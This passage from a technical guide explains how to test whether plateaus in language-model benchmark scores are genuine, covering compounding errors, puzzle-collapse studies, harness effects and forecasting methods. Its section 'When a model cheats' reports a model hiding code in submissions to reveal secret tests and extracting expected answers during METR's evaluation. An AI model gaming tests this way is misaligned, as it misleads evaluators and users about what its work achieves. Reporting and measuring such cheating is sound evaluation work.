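| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

When step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate grows tenfold. A test of 100 single steps could easily miss the difference, since the weaker model gets a perfect score 37% of the time. A test of 1,000-step tasks can miss progress too, because scores stay close to zero as step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, even though the length a model can complete doubles.

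The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. If a model with 99% step accuracy repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the length rises from 69 steps to 693. An error rate that grows during the task shortens the length. If the rate is 0.1% on the first step, 0.2% on the second and so on, applying the formula to the first step's rate gives a length of 693, but the model will more likely than not have failed by step 37.

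### Adding up numbers for as long as possible

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and measured how real models depart from it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the task tested only execution, meaning how reliably a model carries out a plan.

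In one test, seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without written working. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time, so a one-step test would show a plateau from 8 billion parameters upwards. But the larger models kept a running total correct for many more turns.

Even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per step had been constant, it would have been about 95.5%, well below its nearly perfect start. To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with their own. When all of those were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When some were wrong, the models made more mistakes, and greater size did not prevent this, probably because a model trained to continue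 text will also continue a pattern of errors. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The team also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without written working. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of this table applies the formula to their results:

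| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a lead of less than 0.2 points per step. All four models date from 2025, and adding numbers is an unusually simple task. Real projects often have several correct routes and leave room to fix mistakes, so doing well on this test is necessary for long real tasks but, as Sinha's team say, not sufficient.

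### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

A paper from Apple started the best-known dispute about long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi. The model moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
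- Checkers Jumping. The model swaps n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing. The model takes n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World. The model rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than comparable models without reasoning, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning also became shorter, although most models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method did not help. The team suggested that current approaches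 may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Their horizontal axis shows puzzle size, not model scale, so the collapse is not itself a plateau in a scaling curve. But it could easily cause one if a series of models were tested only on the ten-disk puzzle. All of them could score zero, even if the larger ones made many more correct moves before their first mistake.

Success on Tower of Hanoi should collapse in some way as disks are added, even if a model's accuracy per move stays constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. A model with a sound method that slips on 1% of moves would therefore collapse within a few disks, although *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large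 Language Models* (2026) lists abrupt collapse among the signs that a model is matching patterns instead of reasoning.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised four objections:

- Output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, which need 8,191 moves. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
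- Impossible puzzles. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, but the original study counted these puzzles as failures.
- The form of the answer. When the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials.
- The Blocks World prompt. It asked for the shortest solution, which is harder to find than just any solution, although the grading program accepted any.

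Shojaee's team removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from a revised version of the paper. They kept their main claim because the collapse starts with much smaller puzzles. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution has 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. On River Crossing, most models failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair solution takes 11 moves.

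Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how many tokens they have left. Some of the quoted outputs fit this explanation, but with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40, which points to mistakes rather than unfinished answers.

Those early mistakes are also evidence against a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle nearly every time. Even if it had succeeded only 95% of the time, a constant error rate would imply a 66% success rate on eight disks. The actual drop was much steeper, so the models must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles. Random sampling of tokens does not explain the drop either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with sampling and none when it always chose the most likely token.

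Shojaee's team also reject Lawsen's test, which asks for a program. They argue that programs for well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about a model's ability to reason through the steps. This objection is fair if the goal is to measure careful execution. But Lawsen's test shows that a model can produce a correct method and still score zero when it has to write out every move.

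### One move at a time

Later experiments had models solve puzzles in smaller steps. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks up, with ten attempts at each size, so lack of room for the answer can't explain the failure. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make each move with a tool and see the new position, but this did not delay the collapse to larger puzzles. Compounding errors remain a possible explanation in both cases, because every move still had to be right.

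On River Crossing, however, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in about 200 trips, so this puzzle is easier than its size suggests. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Puzzle size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy plotted against size can fall and then rise again.

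Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got past the collapse on Tower of Hanoi by combining single moves with voting. Each call to the model showed it only what it needed for the next move. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

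$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, about one step in 100 million goes wrong, so the chance of completing a million steps without an error is 99%. Meyerson and colleagues report a run of more than a million steps without a mistake, and found that relatively small models without long reasoning were good enough.

But voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this holds for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checkers Jumping. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves, so more votes did not correct the mistakes.

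An average over all the moves would hide this. A model that always gets the same 99 of a task's 100 moves right and the other one wrong has a step accuracy of 99%. It never completes the task, although the formula predicts that it will 37% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé helped models get some of the hard moves right by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. Looking ahead can expose a bad move if it leads to a contradiction. With 12 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with voting alone to 56%. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone can't explain why they were hard.

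Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether models fail because they can't work out what to do. They told the models exactly which disk to move at each point, renumbered the disks so that a memorised solution would not work, and asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They blame small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, which build up until the model picks a wrong token. In a simple case, their formula for the success rate becomes

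$$a = 1-\exp\left(-\frac{1}{r\,c^2}\right)$$

where r is the level of noise. If r is 0.0001, success is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. With a constant error rate, a model that succeeds 98% of the time at 50 steps would still succeed more than 90% of the time at 200. Short tasks can therefore give far too optimistic a forecast for long ones.

The full formula fit most results from eight tasks and three models well, while one that assumed a constant rate of independent errors did not. The good fit is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a version of the formula with a different assumption about how errors build up fit about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt specified a method.

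The collapse on Tower of Hanoi therefore still holds as an observation about models from 2025. Output limits don't explain it, and Dellibarda Varela's team also saw reasoning become shorter once the puzzles were too hard. The zero scores on impossible puzzles no longer count as evidence, and the claim of a barrier to reasoning is now much weaker. Models failed even when they had the method, so the problem is more likely to be execution, and dividing the work differently removed the failure on Tower of Hanoi.

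### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness caused much of the model's poor performance. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits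 from a higher score, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then ran GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

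| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. With the Standard harness, a little reasoning gives worse scores than none, but more reasoning then improves them a great deal. Scores with the Provider Adapter barely change because they are already at the ceiling. Depending on the harness, the same model could be used as evidence that extra reasoning matters a lot or hardly at all.

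Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness changes along with the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%. Astra still led by about 55 points on that harness, so the change of harness exaggerated a real improvement. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, claim an even larger harness effect for Claude Opus 5, with 99.95% in their own harness against 30.16% on the official leaderboard, though they are evaluating their own product.

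ARC Prize wants a neutral harness that gives every model the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models and not from the engineering around them. It also argues that a truly general system should manage under these conditions, since the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. People who took the test had no program-writing tools either. In another harness that allowed code, Astra wrote maze solvers and search programs, and ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

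These are good reasons to keep the Standard harness, but a shared interface can still disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it. Deleting that reasoning makes the test measure how well a model copes with losing its memory as well as how well it learns a game. The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether a model can learn such games, because it adds memory but no hints. The Standard harness has an advantage when ranking models from different companies, since no model developer designed it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

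### When a model cheats

Even with the harness fixed, evaluators have to decide which successes count. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

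GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
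|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for users, who don't want a program that only pretends to work. But this rule can hide a gain in ability. Suppose an older model solves half of the long tasks and never cheats. A newer one could solve 80% honestly but cheats on 40% of its attempts, regardless of whether it could solve the task. It scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, and looks slightly worse than the older model. Counting its cheating as success would give 88%, which is too high. Leaving those attempts out would give the correct 80%.

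Leaving out cheating attempts inflates the score if the model cheats only when it is stuck. A model that solves 80% of the tasks and cheats on the rest would score 100%, while the normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, would give the correct 80%. To choose between the rules, we need to know what the model would have done without cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out these attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

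By the normal rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer points out. A chart with only that figure could therefore suggest stagnation. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon for the same model.

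## How to test whether a plateau is genuine

Several of the faults described above can affect the same curve, and one can hide another. For instance, a better prompt won't raise the score if the scoring program can't read the answers. The checks below therefore start with the easiest and most basic.

### Seven checks in order

1. Read the raw outputs. Take about 50 per model and count how many the scoring program couldn't read, how many hit the length limit and how often the model chose each letter. If such failures increase with model size, or every model keeps choosing the same letter, the plateau is suspect. If the outputs are readable answers that happen to be wrong, the program is not to blame. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 50 outputs puts the true share below about 6%.

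2. Work out the floor and the ceiling. The floor is the highest score that the models could reach without the ability, such as by always giving the most common answer or by reading only the options. For the ceiling, have experts check the answer key on the questions that the best model gets wrong. A curve that lies on its floor or ceiling is weak evidence about ability, because the test can't register a change there. A plateau well between the two needs another explanation.

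3. Put an interval on each score and on the slope. A score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). If x is the logarithm of model size, y the score and σ the standard error of one score, the slope b and its standard error are

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,y_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

If even the upper end of the slope's interval is too small to matter, the data support a plateau. If the interval includes a useful gain, there is too little data to decide. This interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions. Random seeds add more variation, but repeating a training run to measure it is expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper substitute, which is to measure the variation among the last snapshots of a single run. Across benchmarks,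 this correlated closely with the variation between runs that started from different random parameters (R² = 0.82).

4. Vary the format and the prompt. Test every model with letters and with cloze, and try the same number of wordings on each. Choose the best prompt on one part of the questions and report its score on the rest, because the best of many prompts is partly lucky. One fair combination that gives a rising curve is enough to show that the plateau was spurious. If every combination gives a flat curve, format and wording are unlikely causes.

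5. Apply a finer measure to right and wrong answers. Subtract the log-likelihood of the most likely wrong answer from that of the right one. If this margin grows while accuracy is flat, the models are making progress that accuracy misses. If both log-likelihoods rise equally, the models are only getting better at predicting what answers look like, and the plateau stands.

6. Try to bring the ability out. Put solved examples in the prompt, then fine-tune each model briefly on the same few hundred examples. (Fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) A curve that stays flat is strong evidence of a plateau. A curve that now rises is harder to read, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. Giving the same examples to an untrained network helps to separate the two. If it does as well, the examples taught the task.

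7. Predict the score of a larger model. Write down beforehand what each explanation implies, with a range, and then run the test. After six checks, a tester has had many opportunities to find a pattern by luck, and a forecast made in advance removes that advantage.

### A spurious plateau

In this invented example, four models take a test of 500 four-option questions. Each letter is the right answer 125 times.

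| | 0.1 bn | 1 bn | 10 bn | 100 bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter score | 24% | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| Cloze score | 33% | 39% | 46% | 52% |
| Cloze score, question removed | 26% | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| Log-likelihood of right answer | −9.0 | −8.2 | −7.3 | −6.6 |
| Log-likelihood of likeliest wrong answer | −8.4 | −7.8 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Margin | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The harness compares the probabilities of the letters, so every output is readable. But suppose every model chose A on 80% of the 500 questions. At most 125 of a model's 400 A answers could be right, so even if its other 100 answers were all correct, it would score only 45%.

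Uniform guessing and always answering A both score 25%. The cloze scores without the question are barely higher, so the options give little away.

Each letter score has a standard error of about 2 points, and all four are compatible with 25%. Their slope is 1.1 points for every tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.8. The upper end would mean a gain of more than 8 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the letter scores alone don't even establish that the curve is flat. It would take about 1,200 questions for a slope of 1.1 to stand out from zero. (These figures treat the four scores as independent. Because the models answer the same questions, resampling the questions many times gives a more exact interval.)

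The cloze scores have a slope of 6.4 points, with an interval from 4.5 to 8.3. The margin also rises, so the models are getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To check the prompt, the tester could use 100 of the questions to pick the best of ten wordings, then score it on the other 400. This raises the standard error only slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.5 points.

Now suppose that brief training on lettered questions from other subjects raises the letter scores to 31%, 40%, 47% and 55%. That confirms that the letters were the obstacle. Extrapolating from the cloze scores gives about 58% for a model with 1,000 billion parameters, with a range from roughly 52% to 65%. Whether that model gets 60% or 45%, the earlier letter plateau was spurious, but 45% would mean that progress has stopped.

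### A genuine plateau with the same letter scores

If the cloze scores were instead 33%, 34%, 32% and 34%, and the letter scores were unchanged, the models' preference for A could not fully explain the plateau, because cloze involves no letters. The cloze scores would also be 6 or 7 points above the scores with the question removed, so the test could register a decline as well as a gain.

If the log-likelihood of the right answer rises from −9.0 to −6.6, as before, but that of the most likely wrong answer rises by the same amount, from −8.4 to −6.0, the margin between them stays at −0.6.

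After the same brief training, the letter scores are 33%, 35%, 33% and 34%. The models have learned to use the letters, but their scores still don't rise with size. If performance has plateaued, the 1,000-billion-parameter model should score about 33%, with a range from 29% to 38%. It scores 34%, so the plateau counts as genuine.

Even so, the slope's interval runs from −1.7 to 1.9 points per tenfold increase, so the results are consistent with a gain of nearly 6 points over the thousandfold range.

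Some common patterns and their likeliest readings are:

| Pattern | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or unfinished answers increase with size | The scoring program or length limit hides progress |
| Letters flat at chance, cloze rising | The format hides progress |
| Accuracy flat, margin rising | The ability is growing but rarely changes the top answer |
| Right and wrong answers become likelier together | No growing ability to tell them apart |
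| Everything at the floor, wide interval on the slope | Undecided; use more or easier questions |
| Curve flat just below the answer key's ceiling | The test is too easy or its key too faulty |
| Every format flat above the floor, margin flat, training doesn't help | Genuine over the sizes tested |

### Word in Context

The procedure can be tried on a real case, Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing gets 50%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that the 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on the test set with several examples in the prompt. OpenAI tried a number of phrasings of the prompt, and none worked well. GPT-3 also struggled on other tasks that compare two sentences.

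"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that GPT-3's architecture might explain its poor performance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence before it has seen the second. Models such as BERT read in both directions at once, and a fine-tuned BERT had scored 69.6%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because BERT had also been trained on the task, while GPT-3 had only seen examples in a prompt.

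Later papers fill in much of the picture. These are the published scores for left-to-right models:

| Model | No example | One example | Several examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 bn | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Megatron-Turing, 530 bn | 48.6% | 51.3% | 58.5% | – |
| PaLM design, 1 bn | 51.4% | 47.8% | 48.9% | 66.4% |
| PaLM design, 8 bn | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 75.2% |
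| PaLM, 540 bn | 59.1% | – | – | – |

The 0.0% would have stood out at the first check. A model that answers yes/no questions at random almost never gets every one wrong, so the figure must come from unreadable answers or a missing measurement.

GPT-3's 55.3% comes from the development set, which researchers use while they work on a prompt. Wei and colleagues point out that the lead over chance disappeared on the separate test set and did not seem to result from scale. The gap between 55.3% and the test score of 49.4% is about 2.5 standard errors, which is more than sampling error easily explains. A gap that size would be unsurprising if the developers had picked the best of several phrasings on the development set. Choosing prompts on held-out questions guards against this.

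It is unclear how many phrasings would have been enough. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) uses nine for this benchmark, including questions about whether the word has "the same definition" in both sentences or is "used in the same way". If GPT-3 had stayed at 50% with all nine, wording would have been an unlikely cause. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across the GPT-3 sizes could also have shown whether the smaller models were making any progress.

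By fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on Word in Context in 2020, OpenAI could have ruled out the idea that left-to-right models can't do the task. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models*, trained ordinary left-to-right models of the PaLM design as a comparison for their own method. These models scored at chance on the task when prompted. After fine-tuning on a set of tasks that included Word in Context, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 75.2%, above the fine-tuned BERT.

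It would not have shown that GPT-3 already had the ability, because the fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps of 512 examples, or about 10 million examples counting repeats. That is teaching rather than light elicitation. In 2020, it would have been fair to conclude that prompted scores were flat up to 175 billion parameters and that the architecture was not the reason.

OpenAI could not have learned from any check that a larger model would succeed with a prompt alone. The first sign came in January 2022 from the 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), although its 58.5% still needs to be confirmed on a test set, where GPT-3's score did not hold up. PaLM's 59.1% is also modest. With 540 billion parameters, it scored about 9 points above chance, while a fine-tuned model one sixty-seventh its size scored 25 points above chance.

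### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned fine-tuning into a forecast of where a plateau ends. They plotted accuracy against a model's training loss L and fitted a curve that is flat until the loss falls to E and then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = B + A\,\max(0,\; E - L)$$

Fine-tuning on the task moved the bend to weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. The team described the movement with a second formula, in which D is the number of examples and k, α and c are constants:

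$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formulas to snapshots of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, which was close to chance on all four tasks. They then used the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find where the bend really was. The forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss on every task, and often much closer. They also removed the strongest snapshots to see how early the method works. On MMLU and GSM8K, the method could forecast the bend from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test called CoLA, it needed models trained with about half of the computation.

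A small error in loss, such as 0.1, can correspond to a large error in model size. The team also made a forecast for Llama 2 on APPS, a hard programming test on which the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of problems at the first attempt. They predicted that the plateau would end at about 325 billion parameters. The two sizes differed in loss by only 0.15, so an error of 0.1 would make the predicted size wrong by almost a factor of three. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta had not released a larger model trained on the same data.

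Fine-tuning can also raise scores without improving ability. On GSM8K, for example, a model can score 2.6% by always giving the most common answer from the training questions. Snell and colleagues therefore allowed the flat part of the fine-tuned curve to be higher than that of the original curve. They leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up its development. Their formula also assumes that the plateau ends, so it can indicate a permanent plateau only by predicting a bend at a loss that no model could reach.

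### How reliable are forecasts?

Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of 46 tasks (39%), which is a reason for caution about the seventh check. On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, jumped, were too noisy or showed no trend. The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit in one study, not a general success rate for forecasts. A good fit in one study also doesn't guarantee one in another. The team compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three had clearly different trends.

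The text used to measure the loss matters too. On HellaSwag, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie's team measured loss on one of those collections. When the team measured loss on program code instead, one group of models appeared to do much better. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. A forecast based on loss should therefore use models with the same training data.

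Heineman's team looked for a way to tell beforehand which benchmarks allow reliable forecasts. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of the scores from a training run's last snapshots divided by their average. If comparable models score between 30% and 40% with an average of 35%, and a run's last snapshots also average 35% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

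One study used existing models trained on 25 collections of text to check how often two small models ranked in the same order as the large models trained on the same collections. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (a correlation of 0.79). In a separate test on 30 benchmarks, forecasts for a 13-billion-parameter model had larger errors where its scores were noisier (a correlation of 0.65).

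A finer measure often raised the ratio. Bits per byte is the negative log-likelihood of the right answer, in bits, divided by its length in bytes. The table compares it with the usual score. Agreement is between models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and coin tosses would give 50%:

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Agreement, usual score | Agreement, bits per byte |
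|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

With the usual scores, small models were no better a guide than a coin flip on the two mathematics tests. However, the paper defines agreement by comparing small and large models on the same measure. The last column therefore shows that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, not that it predicts how many problems they solve. Bits per byte also ignores wrong answers, so it needs the comparison in the fifth check. Using it can also make forecasts worse, as on SQuAD, a reading test, where the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

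Heineman and colleagues also suggest keeping only the parts of a benchmark with a high ratio. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the whole test and improved agreement by 2.6 points. They add that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would be expected by chance, so this evidence is weak.

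This kind of selection makes sense for developers choosing training data, but it is risky for someone investigating plateaus. A subject on which all models score alike has little signal, so dropping it would remove genuine plateaus along with useless questions. Averaging the last few snapshots reduces noise without this risk. On GSM8K, measured in bits per byte, it cut the forecast error from 7.5% to 3.9%.

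### Forecasting methods from 2026

Three papers from 2026 try to get more information out of models whose scores are close to the floor.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read worked solutions written by stronger models. At each token, they recorded measures such as how uncertain the model was and whether the solution's next token was among its top five. They combined the 80 resulting measures into one score and used it to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks, always leaving two benchmarks out when choosing the weights. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Ranking models correctly doesn't show whether a score will rise, so their forecast of accuracy later in training is more relevant here. It covered an 18-fold increase in computation and had about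 half the error of existing methods.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a small neural network to forecast model performance, using 144 training runs with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run's scores and the model's probabilities for individual tokens, the network predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a conventional S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. Its 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time. BoolQ remained difficult, with an average error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for simply predicting the task's average score. A small average error is easy to achieve on curves that stay flat, so it doesn't show that the network can predict the end of a plateau.

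van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier until small models succeed. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and vary the amount of help H. They then fit all scores with one formula, where C is the logarithm of model size or training computation:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; b+\frac{A-b}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

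F is the floor, A the highest accuracy, and b the lower end of the S-shaped curve. More help (H) has the same effect as more scale. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 4, half a unit of H is equivalent to two units of C, or a hundredfold increase in computation. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The team used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across all model families and benchmarks in the comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them.

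Training most model sizes with several random seeds, rather than one, cut the average error of the GSM8K forecasts from 10.2 points to 3.3. The team left out cases in which every model scored zero on the original test because they considered the forecast trivial, but those cases matter most for identifying a genuine plateau. The results show that the method can predict a rise from hidden progress, but they don't show how often it would predict a rise that never comes.

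### What passing every check establishes

A series of models can pass all seven checks and still lie below a threshold. With the curve that Snell's team used, every model whose loss is above E scores the same, so adding more such models makes the plateau look more certain without testing whether it ends. The forecast in the last check tests the plateau only up to the size of the larger model. PaLM's score on Word in Context rose somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so a forecast tested at 62 billion would have confirmed the plateau.

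A plateau found with one set of training text may also end sooner with another. Snell's team compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. The second version's MMLU scores began to rise at a higher loss on the same validation text, so it didn't have to predict text as well before it improved on MMLU.

Testers can search for hidden ability only with the methods they know. Someone who ran every check in 2020 would probably not have used chain-of-thought prompts, which researchers introduced in 2022. Those prompts turned several flat curves on BIG-bench into rising ones.

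A verdict should therefore include the range of model sizes, the methods and the margin of error. For the second invented data set, it would be: "In tests with letter and cloze formats, ten prompt wordings and a few hundred training examples, accuracy rose by at most 1.9 points for each tenfold increase in size between 0.1 billion and 100 billion parameters. A model with 1,000 billion parameters did no better."
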